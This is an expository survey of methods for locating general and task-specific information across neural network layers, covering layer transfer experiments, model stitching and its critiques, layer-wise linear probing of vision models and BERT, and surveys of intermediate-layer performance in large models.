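Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, applied the protocol to a very different kind of network, which receives a position (x, y) inside a square and outputs the electric potential there. A small patch of charge lies somewhere in the square, and the potential is zero along the edges. The potential *u* must satisfy Poisson's equation, ∇²u = s, where *s* describes the charge. Training needs no labelled examples, because the loss measures how badly the output violates the equation and the edge condition at randomly chosen points.

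Moving the charge along the middle of the square produces a family of tasks that differ only in the charge's position. Magill and colleagues placed the charge at the centre, position 0, for the source task and at position 0.6 for the target task. Their networks had four hidden layers. They divided the loss of the frozen transfer network by the loss of the frozen selffer network, so a perfectly general layer would score 1.

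Layers 1 and 2 scored about 5, which was within the variation between runs and so consistent with full generality. Layer 4 scored about 100,000. With all four hidden layers frozen, only the output layer could learn, and it had to construct the new potential from a small set of functions trained for a charge in a different position. Layer 3's score fell from about 64 with 8 units per layer to 18 with 16 units, so a layer's generality can depend on the network's width even within one family of architectures.

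The layers thus again went from general to specific, but other results from ImageNet did not recur. There was only a possible sign of co-adaptation, mainly at layer 3 of the narrowest networks, and fine-tuning transferred layers did no better than ordinary training.

The transfer experiments took hundreds of hours and covered only four widths and one pair of charge positions, so Magill and colleagues developed a faster measure. It uses singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which finds the directions in which the activity of two layers is most strongly correlated. They reasoned that if a layer is general, networks trained on different charge positions should learn similar versions of it. Once the original networks were trained, all the comparisons took about 15 minutes, and the results agreed with the main findings of the transfer experiments.

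They also used SVCCA to examine the first layer of a wide network and found nine main directions. Two carried the original coordinates in rotated form, and the others together marked out the corners, walls and centre of the box. The layer had apparently learned a coordinate system for the box, which helps wherever the charge is. A transfer score could show that the layer was reusable, but not that this coordinate system was the reason.

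### Why a retrained top and a linear readout disagree

At *n* = 7, an AnB network is a linear readout, since only the final classifier is trained. At lower *n*, more layers are retrained, and the two designs can rank layers in opposite orders. For example, the linear readouts of Zhang and colleagues classified ImageNet objects far more accurately from layer 5 than from layer 1, whereas Yosinski and colleagues found that freezing layer 1 did not reduce accuracy but freezing more layers eventually reduced it considerably.

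These results are consistent because several retrained layers can use information that is not yet linearly decodable. A high AnB score therefore shows that the frozen layers have kept most of the information the task needs.

However, a layer that passed its input on unchanged would count as perfectly general by its AnB score, because the layers above it could learn the whole task. So the result for layer 1 does not show how much that layer contributes to the target task.

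A low AnB score is also ambiguous. As *n* grows, fewer layers remain to reorganise the frozen output. Layer 7 may still contain information about B that two or three further layers could extract but a single linear layer cannot. BnB has the same number of trainable layers, but its frozen features already suit B, so comparing the two scores does not show whether the information is missing from AnB's frozen layers or just hard to extract.

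### Joining two trained networks

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, think that a linear readout is too weak to judge early layers and that retrained upper layers can be too powerful. When they froze the lower layers of an untrained 164-layer network and trained the rest, the result could look much like one built on trained layers. They argue for a compromise called model stitching, which joins the lower part of one trained network to the upper part of another, keeps both frozen, and trains only a small layer between them.

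Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They kept the upper layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its lower layers with those of three other networks, one also trained on ImageNet, one on the scene categories of Places, and one on a mixture of both. A stitching layer, a bank of linear filters trained on ImageNet photographs, joined the two parts. Without it the error was above 99%, because two separately trained networks do not store the same feature in the same channel. The unmodified AlexNet had an error of 43%. The table gives the error of each stitched network in percent.

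| Layers replaced | Lower part from ImageNet | Lower part from Places | Lower part from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 1–2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 1–3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 1–4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 1–5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The ImageNet column can serve as the selffer control because it shows how much the error rises when two networks that learned the same task are combined. Replacing five layers with layers from Places raised the error by 22 points. Using layers from the other ImageNet network raised it by 7, so the change of task accounts for 15 points. It accounts for 0 points when one layer is replaced, 1 for two layers, 4 for three and 8 for four. Specificity therefore increases steadily with depth here, as it did when Yosinski and colleagues retrained the upper layers.

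Bansal and colleagues turned stitching into a general measure. Let *r* be the borrowed lower part, A the network that supplies the upper part, A₍>ℓ₎ its layers above layer ℓ, *s* the stitching layer, and L the loss, for which they use the test error. The stitching penalty is

minₛ L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

where ∘ means that one function feeds into the next. A penalty of 3 points means that swapping in the borrowed layers raises the error by 3 points. If the penalty is zero or negative, they serve the upper layers at least as well as the original ones did. In convolutional networks, *s* takes the same weighted sums of channels at every position in the image, which limits how much it can compute on its own.

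They found that stitching almost always raised error only slightly. When networks differed only in their random starting weights, stitching them at any layer increased error by at most 3 points. For ImageNet networks trained with and without labels, the increase was at most 5 points. They also stitched layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects into a network that distinguished ten classes. The first half of the animal-object network's layers did as well as the ten-class network's own. Early layers seem to depend little on how detailed the labels are.

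Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and lower layers from wide networks improved narrow ones but not the other way round. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) confirms that stitching is often asymmetric and concludes that claiming similarity requires testing in both directions.

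The method also works on language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes linear maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models from the same family. The residual stream is the running sum to which each transformer block adds its output. With these maps, computation could begin in one model and finish in the other, and the combined model predicted the next word almost as well as the original.

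### Stitching networks that use different information

Bansal and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that successful networks learn much the same internal representations, but a stitch can succeed even when the representations clearly differ. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of small ResNets could feed much earlier layers of another network with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch had found a representation that differed from the one the other network normally uses at that point but still led to similar answers.

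Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this with a seemingly easy requirement that every layer be most similar to itself within one network. When they trained the stitch for classification accuracy, it met the requirement for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 networks and 24% in small vision transformers. Training it to reproduce the receiving layer's usual output, without regard to accuracy, raised both figures to 100%. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had named these two methods task loss matching and direct matching. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to task loss matching producing activity that is unlike anything the upper layers received in training but still leads them to the right answer.

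Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give the sharpest critique in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to classify plain squares by colour and another to classify grey handwritten digits. They then passed coloured squares through the lower part of the colour network, a connecting layer called a stitch, and the upper part of the digit network. The stitched network classified every square correctly at every stitching position, even though the squares contained no digits. The digit network classified 99.0% of actual digits correctly.

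Smith and colleagues also removed the lower network. They generated a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions and between 96.6% and 100% at the other four, compared with 76.1% for the unstitched network on real photographs. They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet to the upper layers of one trained on birdsong. When the stitch was just before the final classifier, the combined network sorted photographs from ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78.0% on its own recordings.

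They attribute this to the lower representations already being well clustered. The stitch only has to move each cluster to where the upper layers will give it the right label, whatever its members have in common. Accuracy dropped when they added more noise to the random clusters. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8 and every 8 as a 9, particularly at later layers.

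Like a linear readout, a successful stitch near the output therefore shows little more than that the lower representation separates the classes. The critique is less conclusive at early layers, where random clusters failed on ImageNet, although the coloured squares worked at every layer of the simpler digit network. Lenc and Vedaldi's comparison still supports the weaker claim that, under the same upper layers, layer 5 from Places was less usable for naming objects than layer 5 from ImageNet, whether or not the two represent the same things.

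Failure to stitch is no easier to interpret, because training may have missed a mapping that exists. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two large vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. On a dataset of satellite images, joining them at layer 2 and training the stitch only on the labels gave 25.1% accuracy. Training the stitch first to reproduce the receiving model's final output, and then on the labels, raised accuracy to 51.7%. Much of the apparent incompatibility had been a failure of optimisation, as in the BnB networks. To control for the stitch itself, a small nonlinear network, Mai and colleagues inserted the same trainable module into each model alone, and the combined models still did better.

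Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the critique and try to repair the method by using what the lower network ignores. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the lower network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They train the stitch on such images, with the intact upper network's response to each image as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs. If both networks rely on the same features, the upper network should also respond to the artificial image as it does to the photograph. If they rely on different features, the upper network's responses give the stitch misleading targets, and the stitched network does badly on the test.

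Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to classify photographs from a single coloured pixel added to each one. Ordinary stitching made its deep layers seem highly compatible with a normal network, but under the new procedure, agreement between the stitched network and the normal one quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their starting weights remained much more compatible, and networks trained by different methods fell in between. This is the order one would expect, but the researchers acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check it against, and they tested only image classifiers.

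## Many tasks placed on one scale of depth

If a network's layers progress from low-level to high-level features, colour should be easiest to read from an early layer, texture from a later one, and object category from one later still. Researchers test this by ranking a set of tasks from simple to abstract, measuring performance on each task using each layer of the same frozen network, and checking whether the best layer is later for more abstract tasks.

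Scores on different tasks are not comparable, since 80% may be easy on one task and impossible on another, so researchers reduce each profile to a single layer number and compare those numbers instead. A target is first readable at the earliest layer where the readout clearly beats a baseline, and best readable at the layer with the highest score. *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks* gives figures for both, using an eight-layer convolutional network and 30 kinds of scene. The readout scored 40.8% from layer 1, where guessing would give 3.3%. It peaked at 90.3% at layer 6 and fell to 84.6% at layer 8. Scene type was therefore first readable at layer 1 and best readable at layer 6, though neither number identifies the layer that computed the information.

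### Colour, texture, edges and distance

Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021), in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*, wanted to let online shops search clothes by colour or pattern without training a new classifier for every attribute. They ran 1,000 clothing images in ten colours, and another 1,000 in ten patterns such as stripes, leopard print and paisley, through a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged each channel over all positions in the image, then classified each image by its five nearest neighbours. The table gives accuracy in percent.

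| Block of ResNet-50 | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.7 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 93.9 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

Colour is most readable at block 2 and texture at block 4, as the low-to-high account predicts. Because the two profiles cross, they are stronger evidence than a single rising curve would be. The growing number of channels in ResNet-50 could help explain why texture improves, but not why colour gets worse at the same time.

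Block 5 may still encode colour despite the fall in colour accuracy. A nearest-neighbour readout counts all differences between two images, so differences in shape or type of garment can outweigh colour even if a linear readout could still separate red from blue. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) describes examples, from models that process images and text together, in which colour stays linearly separable alongside object category and position. How long low-level features dominate also depends on the network. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) checked whether images that are close together in a layer share simple properties such as edge density and colour warmth. They largely did in the early layers of every model, and this continued until the late layers in DINOv2 and iGPT, two models trained without category labels.

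In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Sanghavi divided each picture into 196 patches and fitted linear readouts to the patch representations at each layer. One readout predicted whether a patch overlapped an outline that people had drawn. The other predicted the distance to the surface shown in a patch, using photographs of rooms. In the table, higher scores are better for outlines and lower scores are better for distance.

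| Layer | Outlines (average precision) | Distance (mean error in metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.127 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 |
| 4 | not listed | 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 |

Sanghavi places the peak for outlines at layer 5 and the peak for distance at layer 8, and treats as the central finding that local structure comes first and overall layout two or three layers later. The results hardly support a gap that large. The distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the reported precision, and with a larger, nonlinear readout, outlines peaked at layers 6 and 7 and distance at layer 6.

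How the two curves change across layers is better evidence than where they peak. By layer 3, the outline score had completed 96% of its climb from layer 0 to its best value, while the distance error had completed only 20% of its fall. By layer 4, the distance error had completed 95% of its fall. Outlines therefore become readable before distance, but only by roughly one layer. An untrained copy of the network stayed near 0.60 for outlines and 1.1 metres for distance, so most of what the readouts recovered at the middle layers depended on training.

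A shortcut can also make a target seem readable too early. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether readouts could tell an object from its background. On natural images, readouts from early layers beat chance. The same early-layer readouts performed at about chance when tested on artificial shapes designed to isolate particular cues, such as convexity. They had apparently used features that tend to accompany foreground objects in photographs, so testing on photographs alone would have made figure and ground seem readable several layers too early.

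Shape and category are similarly hard to separate, since objects in the same category, such as bananas, tend to have the same shape. In *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) used images in which shape and category vary independently, and compared both with the activity of each layer. Category information independent of shape peaked at the last fully connected layer in every network they tested.

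Labelling individual features gives similar results. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for about 6,600 features in three vision transformers, which move from colours and lines in early layers towards objects in later ones. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) also found that neurons in later layers respond to more complex concepts. These studies describe what activates a feature and involve no target task, so they don't show how much a readout could recover.

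### Position, size and pose improve with depth

In the usual account of vision, recognising an object means responding to it in the same way wherever it appears. Neurons at higher stages do this by pooling over larger areas of the image. Information about category should therefore increase from stage to stage, while information about position decreases. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo published a test of this prediction in 2016, and Yamins (2025) describes the results in *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*.

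The test used 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, including animals, boats, cars and chairs. The researchers varied each object's position, size and pose at random and placed it on an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. They took a convolutional network trained to categorise other photographs, then fitted linear readouts to each of its six layers. Some readouts predicted the category, and others predicted properties independent of it, such as horizontal position, size and rotation.

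Category became easier to read at each successive layer, as expected, but so did position, size and rotation. The top hidden layer had the highest score on every task the researchers measured. As the network got better at categorising objects during training, readouts of its top hidden layer also got better at locating them, although nothing in the training rewarded this and the usual account predicts the opposite.

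The researchers also fitted readouts to recordings from macaque brains, using neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, and in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area in the chain that supports object recognition. They compared these with readouts from raw pixels and from a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. IT scored higher than V4 and the V1 model on all the tasks, and V4 scored higher than the V1 model on most. The researchers extrapolated that about 700 recording sites in IT would match human performance, averaged over the tasks, while V4 would need thousands or millions of sites for most tasks.

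The order reversed with simpler images. When the stimulus was a striped patch on a plain grey background, the V1 model estimated its position and orientation better than V4 or IT did. This is probably because a lone patch can be located by finding any contrast, whereas locating a car in a street scene requires separating it from everything else. Whether position is a low-level or high-level property therefore depends on the images, so a ranking of tasks from simple to abstract has to take them into account.

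Both position and category, regardless of position, can become easier to read out from a layer if the two vary along different directions in the representation, because a linear readout for one need not depend on the other. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* calls such a representation factorized and finds that factorization of position and category increases across the macaque visual system, along with invariance. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, monkeys trained on objects had about 20% more linearly readable information about vertical position in IT than untrained monkeys.

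These results don't contradict the finding that colour peaks early in ResNet-50, but they show that low-level properties aren't always most readable in early layers. They are harder to reconcile with the results from Sanghavi's network, where outlines and distance both became less readable by the last layer. This may be because Hong and colleagues asked about the object the network was categorising, while Sanghavi asked about every patch, including bare walls. The architectures also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

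### Eight language tasks in BERT

Language seemed to offer a cleaner scale. Many older language-processing programs first labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then analysed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT, a transformer, follows a similar order. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words of English by filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another, and nobody built these stages into it.

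They used eight tasks:

- part of speech, such as noun or verb;
- constituents, or phrase types such as noun phrase;
- dependencies, grammatical relations between two words, such as a verb and its subject;
- entities, such as person or organisation;
- semantic roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it;
- coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing;
- proto-roles, finer properties of a participant in an event;
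- relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect.

In all eight tasks, the readout receives the vectors for one or two spans of text, each a word or a run of words, and predicts a label. To predict the role of "toronto" in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", it receives only the vectors for "smoked" and "toronto", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the readout predicts.

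To locate each task, Tenney and colleagues used two measures. For the first, the readout receives a weighted sum of all the layers, and it learns the weights while it learns the task. If sₗ is the weight on layer ℓ, with all the weights positive and adding up to 1, then

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · sₗ, summed from layer 0 to layer L

where layer 0 holds the word vectors before any context has been added. The other measure builds on the cumulative readouts described earlier, which see every layer up to ℓ. If Δₗ is the gain in F1 from adding layer ℓ, then

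expected layer = (Σ ℓ · Δₗ) / (Σ Δₗ), summed from layer 1 to layer L

This is roughly the layer at which an average example becomes solvable, leaving out examples that are solvable from layer 0 alone and those that are not solvable at any layer.

### A four-layer example

The following invented numbers describe a network with four layers above the word vectors.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
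|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech: mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Part of speech: cumulative F1 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Part of speech: gain | – | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Coreference: mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coreference: cumulative F1 | 60 | 64 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Coreference: gain | – | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

For part of speech, the centre of gravity is 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.9, and the expected layer is (1·10 + 2·4 + 3·1 + 4·0) / 15 = 1.4. For coreference, the centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.05 + 1.20 = 2.75, and the expected layer is (1·4 + 2·6 + 3·8 + 4·2) / 20 = 2.4. Part of speech falls at an earlier layer than coreference on both measures.

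Each measure can also mislead. The centre of gravity is 2.0 for a task whose weights are 0.2 on every layer, and also for a task that relies equally on layers 0 and 4 and not at all on the layers between, though neither task is located at layer 2. The expected layer can mislead when adding a layer lowers the score. If adding layer 4 had lowered the part-of-speech score by one point because the readout overfitted, the expected layer would have fallen from 1.4 to about 1.2, although nothing about the earlier layers had changed.

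### The order in BERT and its exceptions

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same order for five tasks: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, and coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth.

Entities fit this order less neatly than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the results show that many entities were already solvable at layer 1, others became solvable gradually, and the weights were only weakly concentrated in the high layers. The weights for relations and proto-roles were nearly even across the network. In general, information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread out. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT represents the semantic tasks poorly or whether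 meaning is harder to localise in any model.

Expected layer and centre of gravity agreed much better on the order of tasks than on their location. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. Expected layer is therefore closer to the point where a task becomes readable, and centre of gravity to the point where it is most readable. In BERT, these points can be ten layers apart.

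The pipeline order is an average over many sentences, and individual sentences often departed from it. In the example about Toronto, readouts of the 12-layer model had settled on the semantic role by layer 2 or 3. They first classified "Toronto" as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only between layers 3 and 7, according to Tenney and colleagues' conference poster. Here the more abstract decision came first and could have helped with the simpler one.

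Tenney and colleagues described the work as exploratory, limited to one model, and subject to the general limits of readouts. Later papers citing the work often reduced it to surface features in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

### One task, several layers

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the test in Dutch. They compared a Dutch BERT with a multilingual one trained on 104 languages, using part of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order. Weights were highest in the middle, around layers 5 to 9 of 12, and the multilingual model peaked earlier on every task. The researchers suggest that late layers become less useful because the model has to turn its representations back into words at the output.

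They then examined the part-of-speech task more closely. The readouts from all 13 layers (counting the word vectors) in both models were correct on 85% of the test words, so they focused on the 1,720 words that at least one readout got wrong. Accuracy on pronouns, determiners and other closed classes, which rarely gain new members, rose over about six layers and then held steady. Accuracy kept rising for longer on verbs than on nouns, and it fell in later layers on adjectives and adverbs. Readouts from later layers were less likely to mistake a verb for a determiner but more likely to mistake a noun for an adjective.

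The overall peak for part of speech is thus an average of several profiles with different shapes. De Vries and colleagues also found layers where an ordinary readout lost accuracy but a cumulative one gained, so a layer can add some usable information while losing other information. The question of which layer "does" part of speech has no good answer in these models, even though it is one of the simpler language tasks.

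### The distance between words

Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are, as well as in abstractness. A coreference decision may link words 20 positions apart, while an entity is usually a few adjacent words. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) asked how much of the tasks' order by layer comes from this difference in distance. They defined context length as the distance between the first and last token a label depends on. Using the 12-layer BERT, they then recomputed the expected layers of seven of the eight tasks (all except part of speech) for examples of similar context length.

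Their results reproduced the original findings but undermined the interpretation. The expected layers of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations all rose when the dataset included longer examples. Within every range of lengths, entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies. But in a dataset with only dependencies of length 9 or more and entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

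Differences in example length can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 on short examples and 5 on long ones, while entities have 4 and 6. Entities come later at both lengths. But if a dataset's dependency examples are all long and its entity examples are all short, dependencies get 5 and entities get 4, so dependencies appear to come later.

Milder adjustments also changed the results. When Slobodkin and colleagues gave two tasks the same distribution of lengths, the gap between them grew by 1.24 layers in one case, a more than fiftyfold increase, and shrank by 86% in another. When they allowed every possible distribution, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

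Choosing different lengths can produce only 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks, or about 4%, though the paper is usually summarized by the 196 alone. Many of those 196 also require extreme datasets like the one above. The result shows that published orders partly reflect the make-up of the test data, and that small differences in expected layer mean little. A looser order could still hold across lengths.

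### Whether there is a pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) went further in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and questioned whether there is an order to explain. They began with the study that the bottom, middle and top formula comes from, by Jawahar and colleagues (2019). That study used ten tasks in three groups: surface tasks, such as predicting a sentence's length; syntactic tasks, such as detecting swapped words; and semantic tasks, such as spotting a replaced noun or verb.

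Niu and colleagues measured the agreement between these groups and each task's best layer with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks but fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. The surface tasks peaked at layers 3 and 4, the syntactic tasks at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks also between layers 6 and 9. Some of these peaks were slight. On the tense task, for example, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

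For Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the correlation with the pipeline order was very strong for the expected layer (0.933) and weak for the centre of gravity (0.319, which could easily be due to chance with eight tasks). The weak correlation is less evidence against the pipeline order than it seems, because several of the tasks have nearly even weights. Such tasks get a centre of gravity near the middle of the network whatever their place in the pipeline, as in the four-layer example.

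Niu and colleagues' objection to the expected layer is more serious. For every task, the largest gain came in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came in the very first. Differences in expected layer therefore come largely from small later gains, which the formula multiplies by large layer numbers. The formula also treats the steps from layer 1 to 2 and from layer 20 to 21 as equal, although layer numbers only give an order. By this reading, the data fit equally well with all kinds of information running in parallel through the whole network, with semantic information spread more evenly.

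Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a readout that learns which words and layers to weight for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random starting points per task. Surface tasks again used lower layers, and τ was 0.503 with these tasks included and 0.134 without them. The preferred layer varied considerably between sentences. For detecting swapped words, its standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one starting point and 0.78 with another. The preferred words were much more stable. When identifying a verb's tense, for instance, the readout concentrated on the verb at every layer.

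This is good evidence against neat stages, but a weaker test of syntax against semantics than it appears. Three of the five "semantic" tasks are tense, subject number and object number, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. If so, their overlap with the syntactic tasks is what we would expect from a pipeline. GridLoc also treats attention weights as measures of importance, which other researchers dispute.

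### The order in large language models

Results from later models partly support the pipeline. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by semantics as an emerging consensus about large language models, but its own linear analysis only partly confirms this order. The evidence that models encode syntax is stronger than the evidence about which layers encode it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 147 studies that used readouts to look for syntactic information, and 85% of them found it.

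Other results don't fit a steady progression from words to meaning across layers. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that the meaning of words in context could best be read from around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32, but in models like BERT, later layers are usually more informative about meaning. Llama-2 predicts the next word, while BERT fills in missing words using the context on both sides, so the best layer for meaning may depend on what the model has to produce.

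*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the top. Information about which words a text contains was hardest to recover across a broad range of middle layers, but semantic scores showed no matching gain there. This fits poorly with the idea that a model gradually replaces information about words with information about meaning. It fits better with de Vries and colleagues' suggestion that a language model's representations move away from individual words and then have to return to them, because the model outputs words.

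Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, found that useful information is also spread across layers in frozen language models. They trained a small network to combine all the layers, and its predictions drew on many of them about equally. On a task with 77 kinds of banking query, the combination scored 92.9% with Llama 3, compared with 71.9% for the best single layer. A nonlinear readout of the last layer alone reached 86.7%, so not all of the gain came from combining layers.

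Their results also cast doubt on using mixing weights, as the centre of gravity does, to locate information in a model's layers. A learned weighted sum of layers scored below the best single layer in all 20 combinations of four models and five classification tasks. The sum could have matched that layer by putting all its weight there, but the readouts evidently didn't find those weights.

The evidence for the low-to-high order is strongest at the lower end. Colour and outlines need few layers in image classifiers, as do surface properties such as sentence length in BERT. Above that, syntax comes before semantics on average, but the difference is so small that changing the examples, the measure or the random starting point can change it. The evidence is weakest for the idea that low-level information disappears as high-level information appears, since position and size became more readable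 along with category.

None of these orders shows where a network computes anything. Information that a transformer adds to the residual stream at layer 3 can remain readable at every later layer, and it may be easiest to read at layer 9 if the blocks between remove something that interfered with the readout. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examined two related grammatical contrasts in 13 language models, and the two peaked at different layers in every model. The paper calls reporting only the peak "opportunistic" and gives the share of layers at which an effect holds. The contrasts could be read out at many layers, but transplanting activity from one sentence into another had an effect mainly around one layer.

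## Surveys of every layer in large pretrained models

Engineers who use a large pretrained model as a frozen feature extractor have to choose which layer to read, and they usually choose the last. Since 2025, several groups have tested this habit by scoring every layer of many models on dozens of target tasks. They look for the layer with the highest score, without ranking the tasks from simple to abstract as Tenney and colleagues did in their study of BERT. Because they cover so many models and tasks, they can show how much the best layer varies.

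### Middle layers of language models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, scored every layer of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection for comparing representations of text. The models included BERT, two transformers that predict the next word (Pythia and Llama 3), and Mamba, a non-transformer that reads text one token at a time and updates a running state.

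On nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up the network. The same pattern appeared in Mamba, so the advantage of middle layers does not seem to depend on the transformer architecture.

A higher score for some layer than for the last is only weak evidence that the layers differ in quality. Scores are slightly noisy, so the highest of many will usually exceed the last even if all the layers are equally good. The size of the gain therefore matters more than its existence, and an average gain of 16% is too large to be noise.

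Only ten of the 32 tasks involve classification. In most of the others, such as clustering texts by topic or rating the similarity of two sentences, the score depends on distances between representations, with no fitted readout. The last layer may therefore contain linearly decodable information that these tasks do not measure, as with the nearest-neighbour readout of colour in ResNet-50.

### Eight reading points in a transformer block

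Odonnat and colleagues fitted more than 144,000 readouts, all of them linear and all on classification tasks. They tested 15 vision models on 18 image datasets and nine language models on 24 text tasks in 31 languages. The vision models have 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and the language models have 1 billion to 12 billion.

They also read each layer in more than one place. A transformer layer, or block, has an attention half, in which each token takes in information from other tokens, and a feedforward half, which processes each token separately. Each half works on a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its result back to the stream. This gives eight reading points, in order:

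1. the first normalisation, a copy of the residual stream with each token's vector rescaled to a standard size;
2. the attention output, which is what each token has gathered from the others;
3. the first residual sum, or the stream after the block adds the attention output;
4. the second normalisation, a rescaled copy of that sum;
5. the first feedforward layer, a set of weighted sums that typically makes the vector about four times as wide;
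6. the activation, which is the widened vector after a nonlinear function;
7. the second feedforward layer, which brings the vector back to its original width;
8. the second residual sum, or the stream after the block adds the feedforward output.

When other studies report a score for a transformer layer, it usually comes from the last of these locations. Odonnat and colleagues scored all eight in every block, or between 96 and 384 per model. At each location, they averaged the token vectors into one and fitted a logistic regression.

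### Best layer, best module and best pair

The paper calls the eight reading points modules. If acc(ℓ, m) is the accuracy at layer ℓ and module m, the gain over the usual choice is

g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last layer, residual stream)

Odonnat and colleagues then define three gains, depending on what the experimenter may vary:

best-layer gain = the highest g(ℓ, residual stream) over all layers

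best-module gain = the highest g(last layer, m) over all modules

best-pair gain = the highest g(ℓ, m) over all layers and modules

The accuracies below are invented to show why the last of these can be much larger than the other two.

| | Residual stream | Second normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 62 | 66 |
| Layer 24 (last) | 60 | 61 |

Here the best-layer gain is 2 points, the best-module gain is 1 and the best-pair gain is 6. Varying only the layer would recover a third of the best-pair gain. The next table gives the average share that simpler strategies actually recovered.

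| Where the experimenter reads | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer of the residual stream | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| One fixed location | 41.9% (activation, last layer) | 86.0% (second normalisation, 60% depth) |
| Best layer of that same module | 78.1% | 99.8% |

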